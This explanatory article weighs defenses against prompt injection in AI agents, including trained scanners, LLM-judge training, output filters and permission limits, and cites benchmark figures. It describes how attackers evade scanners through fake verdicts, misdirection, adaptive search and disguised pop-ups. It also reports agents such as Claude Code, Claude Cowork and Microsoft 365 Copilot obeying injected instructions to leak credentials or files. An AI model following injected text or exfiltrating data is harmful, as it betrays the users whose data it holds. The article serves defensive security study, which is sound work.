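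To measure false alarms better, the researchers ran WARD alongside agents built on three different models, on 802 ordinary web tasks. It flagged 0.20 to 0.35 percent of steps, and the share of tasks completed fell by less than half a percentage point. The two versions of WebAgentGuard flagged 5 to 14 percent of steps, and task completion fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The drop in completion understates how often a scanner interrupts an agent, because interrupting a task the agent would have failed anyway doesn't lower the completion rate. WARD took about 2.3 seconds per step, less than any of the agents, so it can run in parallel without delaying them.

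### Who attacked WARD, and how hard

Cao and colleagues first tested attacks on the scanner's judgment by adding text that imitated its output format and declared the page benign. Without the second stage of training, the 2-billion-parameter model caught an average of 41 percent of attacks when this text appeared in both the page and the screenshot. With that stage, both models caught all of them. However, the researchers used one fixed text and didn't search for more effective ones. Fake verdicts may also have been an easier test for WARD than misdirection, which changes what the judge assesses. In Kanwat's tests on Shieldstral, misdirection got 96 percent of harmful requests past the judge, while fake verdicts got only 6 to 19 percent past it.

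The researchers also ran both of the paper's adaptive tests themselves. For the first, they reused the inner loop on sites WARD hadn't trained on, with up to ten tries per case. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attack got past the scanner.

| Scanner | Before the third stage | After the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| WARD (0.8B) | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| WARD (2B) | 21.9% | 3.1% |

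The loop clearly helped against this attacker. But the test used the same model and method to write its attacks as the loop did, so it measures protection only against the kind of attack the loop produces. Ten tries is also far fewer than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

The second test used a different attacker, from *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defenses on text tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents. The attacker rewrites an injection in ten styles, then revises the failures depending on whether the system blocked or ignored them. Cao and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.1, allowing about 100 different texts per case. Across 13 datasets, the attack succeeded an average of 3.2 percent of the time against the smaller WARD model and 3.1 percent against the larger. They list 92.1 percent for the first Prompt Guard and 45.7 percent for DataSentinel.

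This is the best evidence that WARD's training carries over to other kinds of attack, but Cao and colleagues give no false-positive rate for these datasets, and a scanner can stop attacks by flagging nearly everything. In *PIArena*'s own tests, Attention Tracker held the attack's success rate to 1 percent, but the average task score without any attack fell from 0.74 to 0.15. The comparison with other defenses also involves different attackers. WARD faced GPT-5.1, but the figures for the other defenses exactly match *PIArena*'s published results, which used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. If GPT-5.1 is the better attacker, WARD's result is more impressive.

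*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) is an independent test that uses pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, pass a security check or grant a permission. The screenshot doesn't show that the button leads somewhere malicious. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The browser agent received a list of page elements with each screenshot, while the other agent received only the screenshot. In the adapted version, a language model had up to ten rounds to revise each page.

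| Attack | Browser agent, no defense | Browser agent, WARD (2B) | Screenshot agent, no defense | Screenshot agent, WARD (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench pop-ups with openly malicious instructions | 35.1% | 0% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Disguised pop-ups, fixed | 89.3% | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Disguised pop-ups, adapted | not tested | 92.0% | not tested | 96.1% |

The first row confirms WARD's published result on the attacks it was built to catch. WARD made almost no difference against the disguised pop-ups, even before anyone adapted them. WARD's loop had produced only attacks whose malicious purpose was in the inserted text, so it did not cover these pop-ups.

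A pop-up that asks the user to sign in isn't obviously a prompt injection, since many legitimate sites display one. The malicious version differs in where its button leads. WARD's preprocessing keeps a page's text and the names of its HTML tags but apparently drops link addresses, so the scanner may never have received the information it needed to tell the two apart.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their attack pages. The retrained scanner detected every attack, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 38.9 percent for the screenshot agent and 76.7 percent for the browser agent. The scanner seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers used a fixed training collection and mention only attack pages in it, so adding harmless pop-ups might have produced a better result. They also seem to have tested the scanner on the same pages they used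 to retrain it, which makes the perfect detection rate weak evidence.

Cao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in one of WARD's failures. The user wanted a list of used bicycles for sale, and the attacker added a box of invented listings that looked like a feature of the site, which WARD did not flag. The researchers note that flagging such boxes more readily would also block useful ones on legitimate pages.

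### Scoring a text by its most harmful part

Kanwat's defense addresses the misdirection of LLM judges. The training teaches the judge to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. If f₀ is the score from a frozen copy of the original judge and S(c) is the set of parts in a text c, the target score is

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max_{s ∈ S(c)} f₀(s) )

Suppose a harmful request scores 0.99 alone and the attacker's harmless text scores 0.01, but the two together score 0.02 because the misdirection worked. The judge is trained to score the combined text 0.99. Kanwat generated the training attacks and so knew where each part began, but once trained, the judge doesn't need to divide texts into parts.

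The training data had 16,250 examples: 5,000 original texts, two altered versions of each, and 1,250 harmless texts whose structure might look suspicious, such as forms and chat logs. Kanwat generated the altered versions in advance rather than in a loop during training. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The training cut the bypass rate against Shieldstral from 75.0 percent to between 0.8 and 1.6 percent in two runs, measured on families of attack that Kanwat had kept out of training. AUROC fell from 0.810 to about 0.802. In a version that also used boundary markers, AUROC fell by 0.010, but the sample was small and the true drop could be as large as 0.041. The training doesn't improve the judge's ordinary performance, and the judge still missed more than half of the harmful texts in the test when nobody was attacking it.

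Kanwat also tried ordinary training on the attacks, labeling each example by whether its original text was harmful. This stopped just as many attacks as training on the most harmful part, but the judge then flagged only about 8 percent of texts in which harmful content followed a harmless opening and misdirecting text. It had apparently learned to ignore whatever followed the misdirection, which would let attackers hide harmful content there. After training on the most harmful part, the judge flagged at least 95 percent of such texts.

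The method worked less well on Llama Guard 3. The bypass rate fell from 82.0 to 2.5 percent, but the judge's false-alarm rate rose from 2.4 to 22.5 percent on harmless text with harmless misdirecting text attached.

Kanwat then attacked the trained judge using knowledge of the defense. The boundary markers in the last column are reserved tokens that show where the untrusted text begins and ends. An attacker cannot produce these tokens by writing text.

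| Attack on 50 flagged texts | Original judge | Trained judge | Trained judge with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the score, 300 queries per text | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| Fixed list of 684 variants | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Search using only harmless text, without misdirection | 35 | 26 | not tested |

The guided search succeeded mostly by placing added material where it had rarely appeared in training. In 34 of its 47 successes, the material came before the harmful request, as it did in only 162 of the 10,000 altered training examples. The tests behind the 0.8 to 1.6 percent figure never placed it there. Kanwat had held out the attacks' format and wording but not their position, so the test was less independent of the training than it looked.

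Better coverage of positions probably wouldn't stop every attack. For 26 of the 47 texts that the guided search got past the judge, harmless text alone also worked, without anything to confuse the judge about its task. That is evasion rather than manipulation, and this training doesn't address it directly. An attacker with the judge's weights beat the trained judge on all 20 texts tested.

### Simpler measures

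Normalizing text means converting it to a standard form before scanning, for instance by replacing lookalike letters, removing invisible characters and decoding encoded passages. Variants that reduce to the same form get the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. Normalization can't help against an attack written in plain, correctly spelled prose. It can also damage code or text in other scripts, and it can discard evidence, as WARD's preprocessing may have done with link addresses.

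Blocking suspicious formatting outright is a cruder option. Kanwat tested a filter that flags text containing any of a list of labels like those in a judge's prompt. It stopped every attack from the training families but missed 23.2 percent of attacks from the held-out families, nearly all because their labels weren't in English. The judge and filter together flagged 58.6 percent of harmless structured texts, while the judge alone flagged 5.8 percent.

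Inspecting the whole input closes gaps that training cannot. In the WARD tests, a scanner called BrowseSafe, which reads only a page's HTML, caught 94.8 percent of attacks placed in HTML forms and none of those that appeared only in screenshots. Inspecting more of the input takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. Kanwat also tried scoring each part of a text separately with the untrained judge and taking the highest score. This takes an extra run of the judge for every part, and 23.4 percent of held-out attacks still went undetected because the program that divided the text relied on the same list of labels.

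Separating instructions from data can help only scanners that take instructions. Kanwat's boundary markers did not help an untrained judge, which had never learned what they meant. The bypass rate was 76.8 percent with the markers and 75.0 percent without them. After training, the markers made no real difference except against the guided search, where they saved 13 of the 50 texts, and that comparison rests on only one training run for each version. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ, which combines similar markers with training, in every case they tried, mostly with text made to look like a message from the system.

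Withholding scores makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change helped. Kanwat's results suggest that this feedback is valuable, since 300 guided queries beat the trained judge far more often than 684 unguided ones. However, the guided search also had more harmless text to draw on, and every success used some of it, so the difference can't be attributed to the scores alone. Hiding scores also doesn't stop a persistent attacker. *PIArena*'s attack doesn't use scores, yet it succeeded 92 percent of the time against the first Prompt Guard and 79 percent against PIGuard, up from 30 and 27 percent for the unmodified injections. Application developers need the scores to choose a threshold, so a provider that hides them from everyone makes its scanner harder to tune.

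A limit on queries restricts how many versions an attacker can try. In Kanwat's test, which used only harmless text, the first candidate beat the trained judge on 6 percent of texts, while the best of up to 300 beat it on 52 percent. A limit of ten queries would have stopped at least half of Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against each scanner. But a strict limit can lock out legitimate users who share an account or network address, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

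Hiding scores and limiting queries don't help if the attacker can practice on another system. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against an agent built on one model and tested them unchanged on agents built on two other models with the same defenses. The pages succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in all 42 combinations.

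## What a scanner adds to a larger system

Training makes a scanner harder to beat, but a persistent attacker can still get some texts past it. A developer therefore needs to know how much an imperfect scanner changes the risk to the whole application. Even when the scanner passes an injection and the protected model obeys it, harm follows only if the application lets the model carry out the harmful action:

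P(harm) = P(pass) · P(obey | pass) · P(harm | pass and obey)

The vertical bar means "given that". A scanner lowers the first factor, and stacking scanners or sending uncertain texts to a reviewer can lower it further. Training the protected model to resist injections lowers the second factor. Limits on what the model can do lower the third and can make it zero for a particular kind of harm.

### The same agent with and without a scanner

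In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the same web-browsing agent with and without a scanner. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The scanner, BrowseSafe-Guard, is a 0.8-billion-parameter classifier that the researchers trained themselves. When it flags a page, the agent receives a notice instead of the page and continues with the task.

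The test had 1,024 tasks, each with a starting injection. Most injections in the benchmark come from live websites. The attacker had up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, one language model analyzed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection.

| Measure | No scanner | With scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
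| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Within 64 attempts, when the attack must change something in the application | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The scanner blocked 94.53 percent of the pages with original injections, but the attacker eventually succeeded on 84.18 percent of tasks. Of those 862 successes, 848 came on pages the scanner passed. In the other 14, the attacker succeeded even though the scanner blocked the page, sometimes because the goal was to disrupt the task.

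The scanner mostly delayed the attacker, lowering the success rate by almost 19 percentage points after eight attempts but by only 9 points after 64. A real attacker who has to plant each version on a website may get only a few tries, so the eight-attempt figures may be more realistic. Even those figures apply only to an attacker who can study the agent's behavior after every failure.

The scanner blocked nearly 95 percent of the original injections, but the number that succeeded fell by only about two-thirds, from 41 to 14. If it had blocked the effective injections as often as the others, about two would have succeeded. Either the scanner misses effective injections more often, or some of the 14 were meant to cause disruption and succeeded because the scanner blocked the page.

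The 94.53 percent figure probably also overstates the share of real injections the scanner would block. The researchers found the live injections among pages that an existing classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged, so the benchmark leaves out injections that both missed. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard on other pages from the same collection.

The agent completed fewer harmless tasks because the scanner flagged 6.93 percent of harmless pages. If one task in 100 involves an attack, then in 100,000 tasks the scanner would stop about 26 of the original injections and make about 6,600 harmless tasks fail, or 250 failures for each attack stopped. If attackers had eight attempts each, it would stop about 186 attacks, with 35 harmless tasks failing for each attack stopped.

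A higher threshold would reduce that drawback. In a separate detection test on pages in the same text format, raising the threshold cut the share of harmless pages flagged from 7.40 to 0.88 percent but also lowered the F1 score from 0.933 to 0.906.

Chen and colleagues also gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when classifying it. A separate scanner can therefore catch injections that the protected model would follow, even if the scanner uses that same model. But general-purpose models also flagged many harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest F1 score among them, flagged 14 to 15 percent.

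### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Halving the chance per attempt to 2.5 percent lowers that only to 80 percent. With a scanner that catches 95 percent of attacks, the chance per attempt is 5 percent only if the model obeys every injection that gets through and the application lets the model do the harm. Otherwise the chance is lower.

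Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. If the average success rate is 5 percent, each attempt could have a 5 percent chance of succeeding against any target. Or attempts could always succeed against one target in 20 and never against the rest, in which case repeated attempts won't get the attacker past more than 5 percent of targets. Resending the same text to the same classifier doesn't help, because the text normally gets the same score.

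Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the original injections succeeded 1.37 percent of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would succeed on about 10 percent of tasks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 60 percent in eight attempts. Its progress then slowed. At the pace of the first eight attempts, it would have succeeded on nearly every task by the 64th, but it still failed on 16 percent.

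Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for a much more resistant system. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. If attempts were independent, a 0.1 percent success rate per attempt would give a 9.5 percent chance of at least one success in 100. The lower result may mean that some targets were much harder than others, but rounding could also explain it, since a rate of 0.05 percent would give a 4.9 percent chance.

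These figures combine the effects of all of a model's defenses. Anthropic says these include training, system prompts, classifiers and probes of the model's internal activity, and the figures don't measure how much each contributes.

### Checking what the model sends out

An application can also check the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, compared nine ways of protecting a chatbot. The researchers put three secrets, such as a login token, in its system prompt. A language model tried to extract them with ten attacks per round, building on the attacks that had worked best. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 for each secret it contained and less for other parts of the system prompt. They considered a defense broken when an answer scored at least 0.9.

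| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input scanner (fixed patterns and an LLM judge) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority for the system prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 |
| All of the above defenses | Not broken in 500 |
| All except the output filter | Not broken in 500, but leaked slightly |

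The input scanner broke before any other defense. Each of the five defenses that broke did so in a single series of attacks, so the exact order may be partly luck. Only the two setups with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks an answer if it contains text from the system prompt. An attacker can word a request in countless ways, but the filter only has to compare the answer with text the developer already knows.

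The results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that a model can't enforce its own security. Without the output filter, the combined defenses let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, and the worst scored 0.10. A single secret would have added 0.3, so these defenses, which included the input scanner, also kept all three secrets.

The test also favored the output filter because both the filter and the scoring looked for exact matches. A reworded or encoded secret could have escaped both and gone uncounted, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They tested only single messages typed directly into the chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

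Leaked secrets are unusually easy for an output filter to catch, because the developer can list them in advance. An email assistant handles private text that nobody has listed, and an injected instruction to transfer money may not leak anything. In such cases, the developer has to limit what the agent can do.

### Limits that don't depend on recognizing an attack

If an agent has no permission to delete files, no email can make it delete them, however convincing. Similarly, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, says a system is at risk of data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if nobody identifies the malicious text.

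Microsoft (2025) calls such measures deterministic because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It calls its Prompt Shields scanner probabilistic because the scanner makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some.

Developers can also control how data flows through an application by tracking which text came from an untrusted source and what it has influenced. For example, once an assistant has read an email from outside the company, the application could block it from sending anything outside until the user approves. The rule applies to every outside email, so an attacker can't get around it by disguising an injection as an ordinary request.

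The rule also restricts harmless work. A user who wants the assistant to answer customers has to approve each message, and people who approve many requests stop reading them carefully. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 percent of permission requests. When Anthropic confined the agent to a sandbox, an environment that restricts access to files and the network, permission requests fell by 84 percent. Strictly limiting the damage an agent can do can therefore reduce how often users have to supervise it.

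Limits can also stop attacks that a scanner has little chance of catching. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking access to the credentials or the outside server would have prevented the theft.

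A limit fails if it allows more than its designers realize. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic then restricted this traffic to requests that carried the user's own session credentials.

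Isolation has other drawbacks. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's own, so it was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. A single email could make Copilot send a company's confidential data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and that the attack also got past fixed rules meant to keep the data from leaving.

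Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more problems in May. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers before Aim published the research on 11 June. It said the flaw had not affected any customers.

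Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content, and it reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages from reaching Copilot in some situations. Both changes apply whether or not the classifier recognizes an attack. The second makes Copilot less useful, because Copilot may ignore a relevant message from a customer or supplier.

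The classifier's miss would have done little harm if Copilot had lacked either access to private files or a way to send data out. The defenses did make the attack laborious, since Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. But once the method was found, an attacker could have used it against many companies until Microsoft fixed the flaw.

### Is a breakable scanner worth having?

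Supporters of scanners can point out that many attacks aren't adapted to any particular defense. PIGuard stopped every static attack in Nasr and colleagues' tests, although their adaptive search usually beat it. Scanning can also be cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the most capable general-purpose models. Meta's open-source toolkit LlamaFirewall combines a scanner, Prompt Guard 2, with checks on an agent's reasoning and on the code it writes.

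A scanner can also alert a company to an attack. Microsoft sends Prompt Shields alerts to its security monitoring software, where a security team can compare them with other suspicious activity. Without scanning, an attack may leave no obvious trace. Anthropic checks tool results before the model receives them because, once an injection has made an agent leak data, the logs record only an authorized action.

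Critics object to relying on a scanner as a security boundary, meaning a barrier that unauthorized requests can't cross. By that standard, a scanner that catches 95 percent of attacks fails. Nobody would accept a password check that let in one wrong password in 20, because an attacker would keep guessing.

In June 2026, Willison applied similar reasoning to models trained to resist injections. He thought the training made attacks much harder, but even after 6,000 attempts had failed, he advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. If those attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, they would put the success rate below about 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence. They are much weaker evidence about how a more skilled attacker would fare with a different approach.

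The critics are right about what a developer can rely on, but a scanner still helps if the developer doesn't give the agent more access because of it. In the BrowseSafe++ test, the scanner cut the number of successful attacks after 64 attempts by about 10 percent. If the developer then gave the agent access that made each successful attack 11 percent more damaging, the benefit would disappear.

Current official guidance also puts more weight on limiting damage than on detection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts detection among several attempts to make language models separate instructions from data, a distinction the technology doesn't have. It recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that others can trick into misusing its powers. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises organizations to control which internal systems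 an AI component can access and what actions it can trigger. Microsoft similarly tells developers to expect some injections to succeed and to combine probabilistic and deterministic defenses.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible requests. Scanners that rely on telltale wording are likely to miss such requests.

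For some applications, no combination of defenses will be enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a system that can't tolerate the remaining security risk may not be a good use for a language model.
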